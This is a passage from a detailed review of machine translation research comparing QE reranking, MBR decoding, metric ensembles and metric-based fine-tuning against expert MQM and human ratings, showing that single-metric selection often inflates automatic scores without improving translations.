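- MBR decoding used COMET as its utility metric.
- The two-stage method applied MBR decoding with COMET to the tuned reranker's top candidates.

The rerankers chose from up to 200 candidates. MBR decoding chose from 50, which took about as long as tuned reranking of 100.

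The researchers also tried each QE metric alone. For German news, COMET-QE raised COMET the most, from 0.580 to 0.601, while TransQuest and OpenKiwi-MQM left COMET below the beam search score. All four metrics lowered BLEU by 3 to 6 points. The researchers chose COMET-QE for the human studies partly because it had the best reported agreement with human ratings. They also wanted to know whether rising COMET and falling BLEU meant that the reranker was exploiting flaws in the metric.

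### Ratings from 1 to 5

In the first human study, professional translators rated 300 sentences of at most 30 words from each of the four datasets. They saw the different translations of a sentence side by side in random order. A score of 3 meant the key information was right but details differed, and a 4 meant the meaning was essentially right but some wording was unnatural.

| Output | News, German | News, Russian | Talks, German | Talks, French |
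|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Fixed reranking | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranking | **4.33** | 3.65 | **3.90**† | 4.05† |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79† | 4.05† |
| Two-stage | 4.30 | **3.72**† | 3.83† | **4.09**† |

† Significantly better than beam search (p < 0.05).

Fixed reranking raised COMET scores on all four datasets but did not raise the human rating on any of them. The human rating fell negligibly for talks in German, by 0.37 points for news in Russian, and by 0.29 points for talks in French. The researchers marked only significant improvements in their table, so it does not show whether these declines were significant.

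The other three methods improved significantly on beam search in seven of twelve comparisons, six of them with the small models. The MBR decoding results contrast with the weak-model test by Freitag and colleagues, where MBR decoding sharply lowered the ratings. One likely reason is that the candidates in the later experiment came from beam search instead of raw sampling, though the experiments also differed in other ways, including the utility metric.

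### The MQM study

For the two news datasets, professional translators and linguists from the translation company Unbabel marked errors using the company's version of MQM. It deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one, so higher scores are better.

| Output | German: major errors | German: MQM | Russian: major errors | Russian: critical errors | Russian: MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
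| Beam search | 139 | 95.66 | 239 | 49 | 79.78 |
| Fixed reranking | 204 | 93.47 | 254 | 80 | 76.25 |
| Tuned reranking | 109 | **96.20** | 141 | 45 | 85.97† |
| MBR with COMET | 161 | 94.38 | 182 | 40 | 83.65 |
| Two-stage | 138 | 95.44 | 134 | 45 | **86.78**† |

† Significantly better than beam search (p < 0.05).

The raters found no critical errors in any German output and at most 17 minor errors in any machine output, so major and critical errors determined the scores.

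With fixed reranking, the raters found 65 more major errors in the German output than with beam search, an increase of 47%. In Russian, major errors rose only slightly, but critical errors, the most severe kind, rose from 49 to 80. Those 31 additional critical errors account for about four-fifths of the increase in the weighted penalty. The rise in critical errors fits with the crucial errors that Freitag and colleagues saw in their own reranked output.

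Tuned reranking removed 98 major errors (about 41%) and four critical errors in Russian. The two-stage method did about as well, and these two methods produced the only significant improvements in the study. MBR with COMET had the fewest critical errors in Russian, but its gain of 3.87 points was not significant. For German, no method improved significantly on beam search. Tuned reranking was 0.54 points ahead, MBR decoding was 1.28 points behind, and the two-stage method was about level. The paper's discussion lists the two-stage method among the top two in both languages, but in its table beam search is slightly ahead of that method for German.

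MBR decoding and beam search had received nearly identical five-point ratings for German news (4.27 and 4.28), but the MBR output had 22 more major errors under MQM. A loss of this size could have gone unnoticed with only the cheaper five-point ratings.

The types of error that improved differed by language. In German, the tuned and two-stage methods sharply reduced errors of grammatical register. An English "you" can become the familiar *du* or the formal *Sie*, and the verb must match, so one wrong choice can affect several words. But both methods produced more lexical selection errors (poorly chosen words), which helps explain why the overall German scores hardly changed. In Russian, they roughly halved the lexical selection errors, with almost no increase in other categories.

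### Which explanation fits?

Poor candidates cannot fully explain why COMET-QE failed. In the first experiment, MBR decoding used the same raw samples and improved on beam search. In the second, fixed reranking lowered the ratings even with cleaner candidates, including on the French talks, where every candidate came from beam search. Poor candidates do seem to make the results worse. When Fernandes and colleagues tried raw samples, all their ranking methods scored far below beam search on automatic metrics in most cases.

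The missing comparison between candidates also doesn't fully explain the result, because tuned reranking doesn't compare them either, yet it had the best German score and nearly the best Russian one. Its score includes the model's log probability, which may have protected it because log probability is usually low for text unrelated to the source. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) provides evidence for this. Professional translators annotated suspicious German-to-English translations, and the study tested which automatic signals detected hallucinations, translations detached from the source. COMET-QE missed almost all of the fully detached ones. The log probability, adjusted for length, was the best signal that did not need a reference. The two kinds of score may therefore complement each other, but Fernandes and colleagues did not report tuned reranking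 without the log probability, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

COMET-QE was more useful with a small pool of better candidates. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations with suspiciously low probability and generated ten alternatives for each by rerunning the model with random parts of the network switched off. When COMET-QE chose among the ten, the share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations fell to about a third. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on 200 sentences, more than half of which had originally produced hallucinations. Three annotators found that reranking with COMET-QE cut hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3. LaBSE, a model that measures whether two sentences in different languages have similar meanings, did slightly better.

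These tests mostly replaced bad translations, so even a random alternative would often have been an improvement. Still, almost all the translations that were already correct in the first test stayed correct. The difference from the 2021 failure may be largely due to pool size. If one candidate in 200 is nonsense that the metric overrates, only about 5% of ten-candidate pools contain any, compared with over 99% of thousand-candidate pools.

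The clearest comparison, between fixed and tuned reranking, supports the explanation that relying on a single metric caused the harm. Both methods used COMET-QE, but tuned reranking added other signals and scored 2.73 MQM points higher for German and 9.72 higher for Russian. A translation that one metric overrates is less likely to be chosen when other scores also count, provided that the metrics don't share the same errors. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more metrics, because tuned reranking also tuned the weights and added the log probability. Selection by one metric isn't always harmful either, since BLEURT-based MBR decoding had succeeded and MBR with COMET at least raised the Russian score.

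Relying on one metric also explains why COMET measured the results poorly. For German news, beam search had the lowest COMET score of the five outputs, but the MQM raters ranked it second. COMET and COMET-QE are closely related models, so selecting with one inflates scores from the other. Pombal and colleagues later measured this effect for MBR decoding with a newer COMET on English to Chinese. Even where the overlap-based metric chrF did not change, selection raised COMET scores by almost 2 points on average. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less.

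The remaining possibility is that COMET-QE was too weak. Dale and colleagues found that its scores did not separate hallucinations from milder errors, and cited earlier work that attributed this to a lack of very bad translations in the training data. Better training data could fix this weakness, and in a later study experts rated translations reranked with the newer MetricX-QE above those from beam search. But the 2021 results showed that a newer metric is not necessarily safer, and translation systems have also improved, which makes it harder to choose between their outputs.

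### Newer metrics and stronger translations

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) reports the most direct recent test by human raters, though they used ESA instead of MQM. CometKiwi was used to choose among 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English-to-Japanese segments from 0 to 100. Reranking raised the average score at all five model sizes, from 45.71 to 62.24 for the smallest and from 69.42 to 74.58 for the largest.

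These gains are much better than the COMET-QE results, but the baseline was a single random sample, which is weaker than the beam search used in the earlier studies. Some of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding unlucky samples, which greedy decoding might also have done. The comparison also covered only 50 segments.

The same study reports a failure in English to Icelandic translation, which most of the models handled badly. For one sentence about prison oversight, a single sample in garbled Icelandic had a CometKiwi score of 0.30. The highest-scoring of 1,024 samples had a score of 0.80 but was almost entirely in Chinese. The larger pool had given the reranker more chances to find text that the metric overrated. Scores on the neural reference-based metrics also rose steadily as the pool grew, so using one of those metrics for MBR decoding might not have prevented the problem.

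The argument that MBR decoding is safer may not hold in general for language models. *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation* (2024) reports that QE reranking reduced hallucinations in their output more than MBR decoding with COMET did. The hallucinations were measured automatically, without expert annotation.

In *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues, 2025), choosing among 32 candidate translations of a whole document raised BLEURT by 5.09 points, or by 2.34 for the longest documents. These increases are substantial, but BLEURT can't replace a human evaluation, because it also rose slightly for the German news translations that MQM raters scored lower after fixed reranking.

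*Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) tested how well newer QE metrics, including CometKiwi, rank good translations. It used data from a project in which two native French speakers had corrected machine translations of more than 6,000 English segments from Wikipedia. The editors saw nine candidates for each segment, with their CometKiwi scores. The language model DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the final text by a wide margin, but CometKiwi ranked it only fifth on average. CometKiwi's scores also tracked quality less well for DeepSeek-R1 than for OPUS-MT, an older and weaker system. Marmonier and colleagues suspect that the metric lacks the factual knowledge needed to evaluate specialized terms. However, closeness to the final text is an imperfect measure of quality, because the editors could see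 the system names and the final text would resemble whichever candidate they started from.

In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested QE metrics against WMT25's human ESA scores. For each source text, they took eight translations from different systems and measured how well each metric reproduced the human ranking. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 100 means perfect agreement, the best metric, a large version of CometKiwi from 2023, reached only 5.2 for English to Chinese and 8.6 for English to Russian. For Chinese, it picked the translation with the highest human score 14.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random choice. Human scores for similar translations are noisy, which limits how well any metric could do on this test.

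Even a small systematic error in a metric can matter when a reranker applies it to every candidate. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,759 pairs of translations that differed in length but that two professional annotators had judged equal under MQM. For translations out of English, MetricX-24 QE gave the shorter one the better score 56.4% of the time. CometKiwi did so 60.4% of the time for translations into English, and 75.7% when the source was Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to mark errors, more often gave the longer one the better score. Combining metrics with opposite biases could cancel part of the error, which is another argument for ensembles.

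As a different remedy, Wu and colleagues had a language model compare the candidates in pairs. They showed the model each pair in both orders to offset position bias, then selected the candidate with the best win-loss record. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, agreement with the human ranking rose to between 22 and 31, depending on the language pair and whether the model reasoned before answering. For Russian, it picked the best translation more than a third of the time. This method restores the comparison between candidates that QE reranking lacks. However, the test used existing human scores, and Wu and colleagues did not have translators rate their final system's output.

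## Did the gains hold for a large language model's translations?

When a single metric was used to choose among translations from a large language model, the gains that experts found with older systems mostly disappeared. Kovacs and colleagues used MQM to compare the greedy output of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro with metric-selected output in six language pairs. In 24 comparisons involving a single metric, the raters found six significant declines and no significant improvement, even though other metrics had indicated improvement in all six cases. Combining several different metrics worked better, and three such ensembles significantly reduced error points across the six pairs.

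### How the comparison worked

Gemini 1.0 Pro is a general-purpose language model from 2023, so the researchers prompted it to translate, with five example translations in each prompt. They drew 128 candidates for each source segment by epsilon sampling, then applied MBR decoding with twelve utility metrics and QE reranking with five QE metrics. Two of the utility metrics and one of the QE metrics were versions of COMET for African or Indian languages.

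The automatic comparison covered 14 language pairs, and the human evaluation covered six of them. English to German and Chinese to English came from WMT's 2023 test set, and English to Swahili, Hausa, Hindi and Malayalam came from the multilingual test set FLORES-200. Raters marked errors in the translations of 400 source segments per pair, with the usual weights. They saw the WMT segments in document context and the FLORES segments in isolation. The same rater scored every version of a given segment, which kept differences in strictness between raters from favoring one version, but each translation received only one rating.

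The paper reports 15 versions per segment for the two WMT pairs and 11 for the others, but its results table has 12 for the WMT pairs, 10 for the African languages and 9 for the Indian ones. The higher numbers seem to include metrics that apply only to other languages.

### What the automatic metrics indicated

This extract shows average scores over all 14 language pairs. XCOMET is a newer member of the COMET family, and "XXL" marks the largest version of a metric. Lower scores are better for MetricX, and higher scores are better for the other metrics.

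| Output | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | **0.656** | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | **89.9** | 80.8 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | **85.5** | 85.2 | 51.7 |
| MBR with COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | **87.4** | 55.3 |
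| MBR with chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | **58.6** |

The best score in each column belongs to the output that the same metric had selected. For QE reranking this is true by definition.

Researchers often select translations with one metric and evaluate them with another. MBR decoding with MetricX cut the MetricX score by almost 60%, and it also raised XCOMET-XXL by 3.2 points and CometKiwi23-XXL by 2.2 (both significant at the 0.001 level). A developer who used those two metrics as a check would have reported that the translations had clearly improved.

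COMET22 fell slightly, by 0.3 points, and chrF fell by 6.9. But BLEU had fallen sharply in the 2021 experiment even though experts found that the translations had improved, so many developers would have ignored a drop in chrF, another overlap-based metric.

### Why a related metric cannot check the result

A second metric is an independent check only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose that two metrics score a translation $y$ of true quality $q(y)$ as follows:

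$$m_1(y) = q(y) + s(y) + e_1(y), \qquad m_2(y) = q(y) + s(y) + e_2(y)$$

Here $s$ is an error that both metrics share, for instance because they were trained on the same human ratings, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are errors specific to each. Choosing the candidate with the highest $m_1$ favors high values of $q$, $s$ and $e_1$. The second metric is unaffected by $e_1$ but includes all of $s$.

Suppose 128 candidates are equally good, each metric's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and the part shared by both metrics accounts for half of the variance. The first metric will overrate the translation it selects by about 2.6 points on average. The second will overrate the same translation by about 1.3 points, indicating an improvement that doesn't exist. Readers can't tell from the second metric's score alone how much of it is inflation.

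Pombal and colleagues found this pattern in individual segments. They first compared English to Chinese translations from two sizes of Tower-v2, a language model built for translation, both using greedy decoding. COMET and chrF agreed on which version of a segment was better more than 70% of the time. When they compared the smaller model's greedy output with its output from MBR decoding with COMET, agreement fell to around 63%, and in roughly a third of segments COMET rose while chrF fell. The correlation between COMET and BLEURT on individual segments was 0.75. Part of that correlation reflects real differences in quality, but much of it could come from errors the two metrics share.

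They also tested whether switching metrics made evaluation more accurate. Using human scores from WMT's 2024 competition, they took every pair of systems in which one had used MBR decoding with COMET and measured how closely each metric matched the human ranking, with 1 as the maximum score. COMET scored 0.828, MetricX 0.822 and XCOMET 0.820. Replacing COMET, the compromised metric, with another neural metric therefore did not improve accuracy.

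The paper's own remedy uses a translation's scores on several other metrics to estimate what its COMET score would normally have been. It also reached 0.828, and among the strongest systems it did slightly better than COMET (0.685 against 0.678). These gains are small, and the correction still relies on metrics that may share COMET's errors.

Language models that act as judges had the same problem. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge model Prometheus 2 as the utility metric for Chinese to English translation, the Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78. Using InstructScore, another judge model, also raised the InstructScore result and lowered COMET.

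### What the raters found

The table shows MQM scores for greedy decoding and for each single-metric method the raters assessed. Lower scores are better, and a dash means the raters did not assess that combination.

| Output | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Swahili | English to Hausa | English to Hindi | English to Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 2.22 | 2.56 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.74 |
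| MBR with MetricX | 2.38 | 3.15† | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 2.32 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 2.60† |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 2.74 | 3.04† | – | – | – | – |
| Reranking with CometKiwi23-XXL | 2.96† | 2.98 | – | – | – | – |
| MBR with COMET22 | 2.07 | 2.65 | – | – | – | – |
| MBR with AfriCOMET | – | – | 0.97 | 1.17 | – | – |
| Reranking with AfriCOMET-QE | – | – | 1.44† | 1.29 | – | – |
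| MBR with IndicCOMET | – | – | – | – | 0.93 | 2.29† |

† Significantly worse than greedy decoding (p < 0.05).

Selection with a single metric gave a worse score than greedy decoding in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The paper's text reports four significant declines: MetricX for Chinese to English, MetricX-QE and IndicCOMET for Malayalam, and AfriCOMET-QE for Swahili. Its table also marks the declines for XCOMET-XXL in Chinese to English and CometKiwi23-XXL in German as significant. With 24 tests, about one would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance, so one of the weaker results could be a fluke. But all six are declines, and the Malayalam result for MetricX-QE is significant at the 0.001 level.

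Greedy decoding averaged 1.52 over all six pairs and MBR decoding with MetricX averaged 1.59, which is not a significant difference. Reranking with MetricX-QE averaged 1.77, significantly worse than greedy decoding.

MetricX improved in all six cases that the raters judged significantly worse. For Malayalam, reranking with MetricX-QE improved the MetricX score from 0.849 to 0.572 and raised XCOMET-XXL from 91.7 to 93.3, while the raters' error score rose by half. BLEURT would have been a better warning, since it fell in five of the six cases. In the sixth, IndicCOMET for Malayalam, BLEURT and COMET22 both rose significantly. BLEURT also fell for MBR decoding with MetricX in Hindi, even though the raters found somewhat fewer errors there than in the greedy output. The automatic scores cover the full test sets and the raters saw only a sample, but this is unlikely to explain such consistent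 disagreement between the metrics and the raters.

### Fewer style errors, more accuracy errors

Kovacs and colleagues divided the MQM error points into accuracy, fluency and "other", which covers style, terminology and locale convention. Compared with greedy decoding, single-metric selection reduced the "other" error points in 19 of 24 comparisons but increased the accuracy error points in 20.

The trade-off is clearest in Chinese-to-English translation. With MetricX as the utility metric, fluency errors fell from 0.42 to 0.28 points per segment and "other" errors fell from 0.42 to 0.30. But accuracy errors rose from 1.72 to 2.57, an increase more than three times the combined drop in the other two.

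The authors conclude that single-metric selection may favor fluent but inaccurate translations, though accuracy losses were much more widespread than fluency gains. The Chinese-to-English results fit this conclusion, since all five single-metric methods reduced fluency errors. For German, only two of the five did, and CometKiwi23-XXL increased them from 0.46 to 0.75. In the four African and Indian languages, fluency got worse in 13 of 14 comparisons.

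An example from an online review shows how a metric can reward an inaccurate translation. A customer phoned the next day to ask whether an order had shipped. The next Chinese sentence means "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." Greedy decoding produced "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon," in which the rater marked one minor fluency error.

MBR decoding with MetricX and with XCOMET-XXL selected the same alternative, in which the seller says they "don't have it in stock yet" but can ship that afternoon. The source does not mention stock. The rater gave this version 10 penalty points for accuracy, the equivalent of two major errors, and 1 for fluency.

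The pseudo-references don't fully explain the error, because MetricX and XCOMET-XXL also scored the inaccurate version better than the greedy one when the reference was a human translation. MetricX gave the inaccurate version 0.259 and the greedy version 0.659 (lower is better), while XCOMET-XXL gave them 1.000 and 0.999 (higher is better). CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22, where higher is also better, both scored the inaccurate version lower (0.70 against 0.83, and 0.68 against 0.74).

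Missing context probably contributed to the error. "Not yet" is only clear after the question about shipping, but the study applied the metrics to single segments. A translation that fills the gap with a plausible detail reads as more complete, and only someone who knows the previous sentence can be sure the detail is wrong.

### Combining metrics by rank

Kovacs and colleagues also tested metric ensembles. Because metrics use different scales, and some run in opposite directions, the researchers combined ranks instead of scores. Each metric $m$ in a set $M$ ranks the 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127 (worst), and the ensemble picks the candidate with the best average rank:

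$$h^{\text{ens}} = \arg\min_{h \in H} \; \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} r_m(h)$$

Suppose four metrics rank one candidate 0, 1, 70 and 85, and another 9, 12, 6 and 13. The first metric alone would select the first candidate, but the ensemble selects the second because its average rank is 10, compared with 39 for the first. The researchers also tried the median rank, the worst rank and the 75th percentile, but raters assessed only ensembles based on the average.

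The main ensemble, rankAvg:noNC, used metrics whose licenses allow commercial use, including MetricX, MetricX-QE, COMET22, BLEURT, YiSi and four metrics based on overlap or edits. A second version, rankAvg:noNCnoLex, left out the overlap and edit metrics. Both left out XCOMET and the large CometKiwi models because of their licenses.

The researchers also tested two-step ensembles, in which QE reranking cut 128 candidates to 32 and MBR decoding then chose among those. The mixed version filtered with MetricX-QE, plus AfriCOMET-QE for African languages, and then averaged ranks from MetricX, COMET22, BLEURT, YiSi and any metric specific to the language group. The narrow version used only MetricX-QE for filtering and MetricX for MBR decoding.

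If the 32 remaining candidates also serve as the pseudo-references, the mixed version requires about a quarter as many metric scores as single-metric MBR decoding over the full pool, even though it uses four utility metrics.

The table below compares these ensembles with greedy decoding and the two single-metric methods that raters assessed in every language pair. The MetricX and COMET22 scores are averages over 14 pairs, and the MQM scores are averages over six.

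| Output | MetricX | COMET22 | Accuracy errors | Fluency errors | Other errors | MQM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 85.2 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.52 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.656 | 84.9 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 0.899 | 84.4 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| Two-step, MetricX-QE then MetricX | 0.662 | 85.0 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 1.53 |
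| rankAvg:noNC | 1.09 | 86.4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 | **1.27**† |
| rankAvg:noNCnoLex | 0.968 | 86.6 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.28† |
| Two-step, mixed metrics | 0.911 | 86.5 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.27 | **1.27**† |

† Significantly better than greedy decoding (p < 0.001).

The rankAvg:noNC ensemble reduced the total error score by 0.25 points, or 16%, equivalent to one fewer minor error in every four segments. It kept the reduction in style and terminology errors that MetricX had achieved alone and also reduced accuracy errors. The mixed two-step version did equally well with less computation.

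Each of the three successful ensembles scored better than greedy decoding in all six language pairs. Six of the 18 differences were individually significant, three of them in Malayalam. For Chinese to English, the improvements were only 0.07 points or less. The paper's text describes rankAvg:noNC as the best system in every pair except Hindi, but its table shows this only for Swahili and Hausa. The mixed two-step version was best for German, with a score of 1.69.

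MetricX would have been a poor guide to these results, since it gave its three best scores to the three optimized outputs that the raters judged worst. COMET22 correctly scored the three successful outputs above greedy decoding and the three unsuccessful ones below it. However, all three successful ensembles included COMET22, so the selection process had raised those outputs' COMET22 scores.

### Why different errors could cancel out

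Kovacs and colleagues suggest that an ensemble reduces the bias of any one metric because each metric overrates different bad translations. The stock example fits this explanation. MetricX favored the inaccurate version but COMET22 did not, and the rankAvg:noNC ensemble chose a version close to the greedy one, with two minor fluency errors.

The size of the effect depends on how closely the errors are related. Let the errors of $K$ metrics each have variance $\sigma^2$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two. Averaging the metrics leaves an error variance of:

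$$\sigma^2 \left( \rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{K} \right)$$

If the errors of two closely related metrics had a correlation of 0.8, a figure invented for illustration, averaging the metrics would reduce the standard deviation of the error by only 5%. Averaging nine metrics that are more varied, with an invented correlation of 0.3, would reduce it by 39%. With 128 candidates of equal quality, the overestimate would fall from about 2.6 points to 2.5 with the related pair and to 1.6 with the varied set. Averaging ranks is not quite the same as averaging scores, but the same logic applies.

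The results are consistent with this account. Two-step selection with MetricX-QE and MetricX, which are closely related, scored 1.53 and brought no improvement over greedy decoding. Two-step selection with varied metrics scored 1.27, but it also used more metrics, so either the variety or the number of metrics could explain the difference. Experts did not rate translations selected by an ensemble of many closely related metrics, which would have separated the two explanations.

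The ensembles may also have helped by favoring more conventional wording, which leaves fewer opportunities for error. Translations selected by rankAvg:noNC averaged 57.4 chrF, almost the same as greedy decoding at 57.2, while those selected by MetricX averaged only 50.3. But the overlap metrics in the ensemble can't be the only reason for the benefit, since removing them hardly changed the raters' scores.

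### Why did single metrics stop helping?

Experts had preferred MBR decoding with BLEURT to beam search in 2021 and 2023. Kovacs and colleagues offered several explanations for why the new results differed, and tested some of them.

They first considered whether unfamiliar types of text had confused the metrics. The WMT 2023 data include speech transcripts and posts from the social network Mastodon, which are rare in the data used to train metrics. If this explanation were right, the losses should be concentrated in those texts. The table shows MQM scores for each type of text.

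| Text | Greedy | MBR with MetricX | MBR with XCOMET-XXL | Reranking with CometKiwi23-XXL | rankAvg:noNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.52 | 3.74 | 2.16 |
| German: user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 3.11 | 4.07 | 2.81 |
| German: Mastodon | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 1.87† | 1.04 |
| German: speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 5.43† | 3.83 | 2.88 |
| Chinese: news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.83 | 4.16 | 3.90 |
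| Chinese: user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93† | 2.83† | 2.62 | 2.06 |
| Chinese: manuals | 1.70 | 2.60† | 2.28 | 2.21 | 1.58 |

† Significantly worse than greedy decoding (p < 0.05).

Text type showed no clear effect. Two of the five significant declines were in Mastodon posts and speech, but all three single-metric methods also scored worse than greedy decoding on news in both language pairs. The earlier successes were all on news, so unfamiliar text cannot explain the conflicting results. Results for individual text types are unreliable, though. Even the increase from 1.95 to 3.47 for German news was not significant, probably because dividing 400 segments by text type left few in each group.

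The choice of metric could also matter. The earlier successes used BLEURT, but the raters in this study did not assess MBR decoding with it. Kovacs and colleagues tried to estimate how BLEURT would have done by measuring how well each metric's scores against the pseudo-references agreed with the MQM scores. They concluded that another metric was unlikely to have produced significantly better translations.

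Their figures support that conclusion less well for German, where BLEURT had a rank correlation of 0.134 with the MQM scores, compared with 0.111 for XCOMET-XXL and 0.089 for MetricX. Across the six pairs, BLEURT's correlation was higher than MetricX's in three and lower in three. All of these correlations are low, and they cover only translations that some method had already selected, which the authors acknowledge is a biased sample. BLEURT might therefore still have worked for German.

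The authors' main explanation is that ordinary output had improved, so the harm from metric bias now outweighed the benefit of selection. As evidence, they note that the greedy output scored better than professional reference translations in most language pairs. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating the experiment with a weaker model. The results also provide some evidence against it, though only weak evidence because scores from different languages are not directly comparable. Greedy decoding had the most error points in German and Chinese to English, where selection should have had the most to correct, yet those pairs had some of the clearest losses.

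A related suggestion is that language models already write fluently, which leaves less room for improvement. This could explain a smaller gain, but not a loss of accuracy. Greedy decoding had only 0.29 error points per segment for fluency, against 0.80 for accuracy. But most of the major errors that disappeared in the 2021 experiment concerned terminology and style, and optimizing for single metrics still reduced errors of that kind in Gemini's translations. In 2021, MBR decoding with BLEURT also reduced mistranslations and omissions, whereas optimizing for the newer metrics made accuracy worse.

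To explain the increase in accuracy errors, the authors point to the design of the utility metric. MetricX compares a candidate with the pseudo-references and does not use the source, so an invented detail that appears in many samples can raise a candidate's score. This may well happen in individual cases, but it is not enough to explain the overall result. MetricX-QE does use the source, yet it increased accuracy errors to 1.06 points, compared with 0.98 for MetricX. CometKiwi23-XXL also uses the source, and it increased accuracy errors for German from 1.06 to 1.53. BLEURT, which does not use the source, had worked well in the earlier experiments.

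No controlled test supports any of these explanations, because the translation model, the metrics, the languages and the test sets all changed at once. An experiment that applied BLEURT and MetricX to both an older translation model and a language model, with the same raters and test set, could separate the effect of the metric from the effect of the model.

### Evidence from later models

Later work supports the finding about related metrics more directly than the finding about translation quality. Pombal and colleagues used MBR decoding with the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tower-v2, with pools of 20 and 50 candidates, and reached similar conclusions each time. For English to Chinese with the smaller model, using COMET as the utility metric raised COMET from 87.22 to 88.38 and also improved CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX, but it lowered BLEURT and chrF.

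They then examined human scores from WMT 2024 for translations that the larger Tower model had selected with COMET. The COMET scores were again inflated relative to the human scores. This extends the evidence of metric bias to a newer model. However, the translations were compared with output from other companies' and researchers' systems, not with Tower's own greedy output, so the comparison doesn't establish whether selection made Tower's translations better or worse. The authors also comment on the lack of human evaluation data for studying the problem.

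*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* found higher human ratings for reranked Qwen2.5 translations, but it compared them with a random sample instead of greedy decoding, so the result does not conflict with the Gemini study.

*Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) applies MBR decoding to a different task, marking translation errors automatically, and proposes varied ensembles of utility metrics as a remedy for metric bias. It says this remedy has been validated in machine translation, but the evidence it cites is the same Gemini experiment, so it does not provide a second test of whether ensembles improve translations from newer models.

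## Did the gains hold when the metric was used in training?

Experts confirmed an improvement in most of the systems trained with a metric, but metric scores were often wrong about its size, and sometimes about whether there was one. Google's TranslateGemma is the main reinforcement-learning system with expert MQM ratings. Experts scored its largest model better than Gemma 3, the general-purpose model it started from, in seven of ten language pairs, about the same in two and worse in one. They scored the mid-sized TranslateGemma worse than the largest Gemma 3 in seven pairs, although its average metric scores were better. Training usually changed other things too, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the metric.

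### Fine-tuning on metric-selected translations

To avoid repeating MBR decoding or QE reranking for every new sentence, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, moved the selection into training. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A teacher model produced 256 candidate translations of each source sentence by epsilon sampling, with a threshold of 0.02.
2. MBR decoding with BLEURT, or QE reranking with MetricX-XXL-QE, picked one candidate.
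3. The researchers fine-tuned a student model on the selected translations as if people had written them.
4. The student translated new text with beam search, at the usual cost.

In self-training, the student starts as a copy of the teacher and learns from the best of its own samples. In the other version, the teacher was PaLM-2 Bison, a much stronger Google language model first fine-tuned on human translations. The student was a translation model with 375 million parameters, the same size as the main model in the first MBR experiment.

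QE reranking produced the training data much faster than MBR decoding. On Google's own chips, scoring the candidates for one source sentence took about 7.65 minutes with MBR decoding and 4.2 seconds with QE reranking, even though QE reranking ran on an older chip.

For English to German, the researchers had about 30,000 sentences with human translations from the 2009 to 2019 WMT test sets. They also drew 200,000 untranslated English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Nine professional translators used MQM to rate five systems on WMT's 2022 test set, which includes conversations, shopping sites and social media as well as news. The last two systems in the table are the model in the third row, fine-tuned a second time on metric-selected translations of the web sentences.

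| System | COMET20 | MetricX-XXL | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, beam search | 57.79 | 80.52 | 1.422 |
| Base model, QE reranking | 59.21 | **82.92** | 1.289 |
| Fine-tuned on human translations | 60.95 | 81.53 | 1.183 |
| Then QE fine-tuned, self-teacher | 61.11 | 81.63 | 1.099 |
| Then QE fine-tuned, PaLM-2 teacher | **62.35** | 82.15 | **1.085** |

Both QE-fine-tuned systems improved modestly on the model they started from, with 7% and 8% fewer error points. The self-taught model improved by 0.084 points, or one minor error in about twelve segments. The paper reports no significance tests for the MQM scores. Fine-tuning on human translations had already produced about 70% of the total improvement from the base model's beam search output to the best system.

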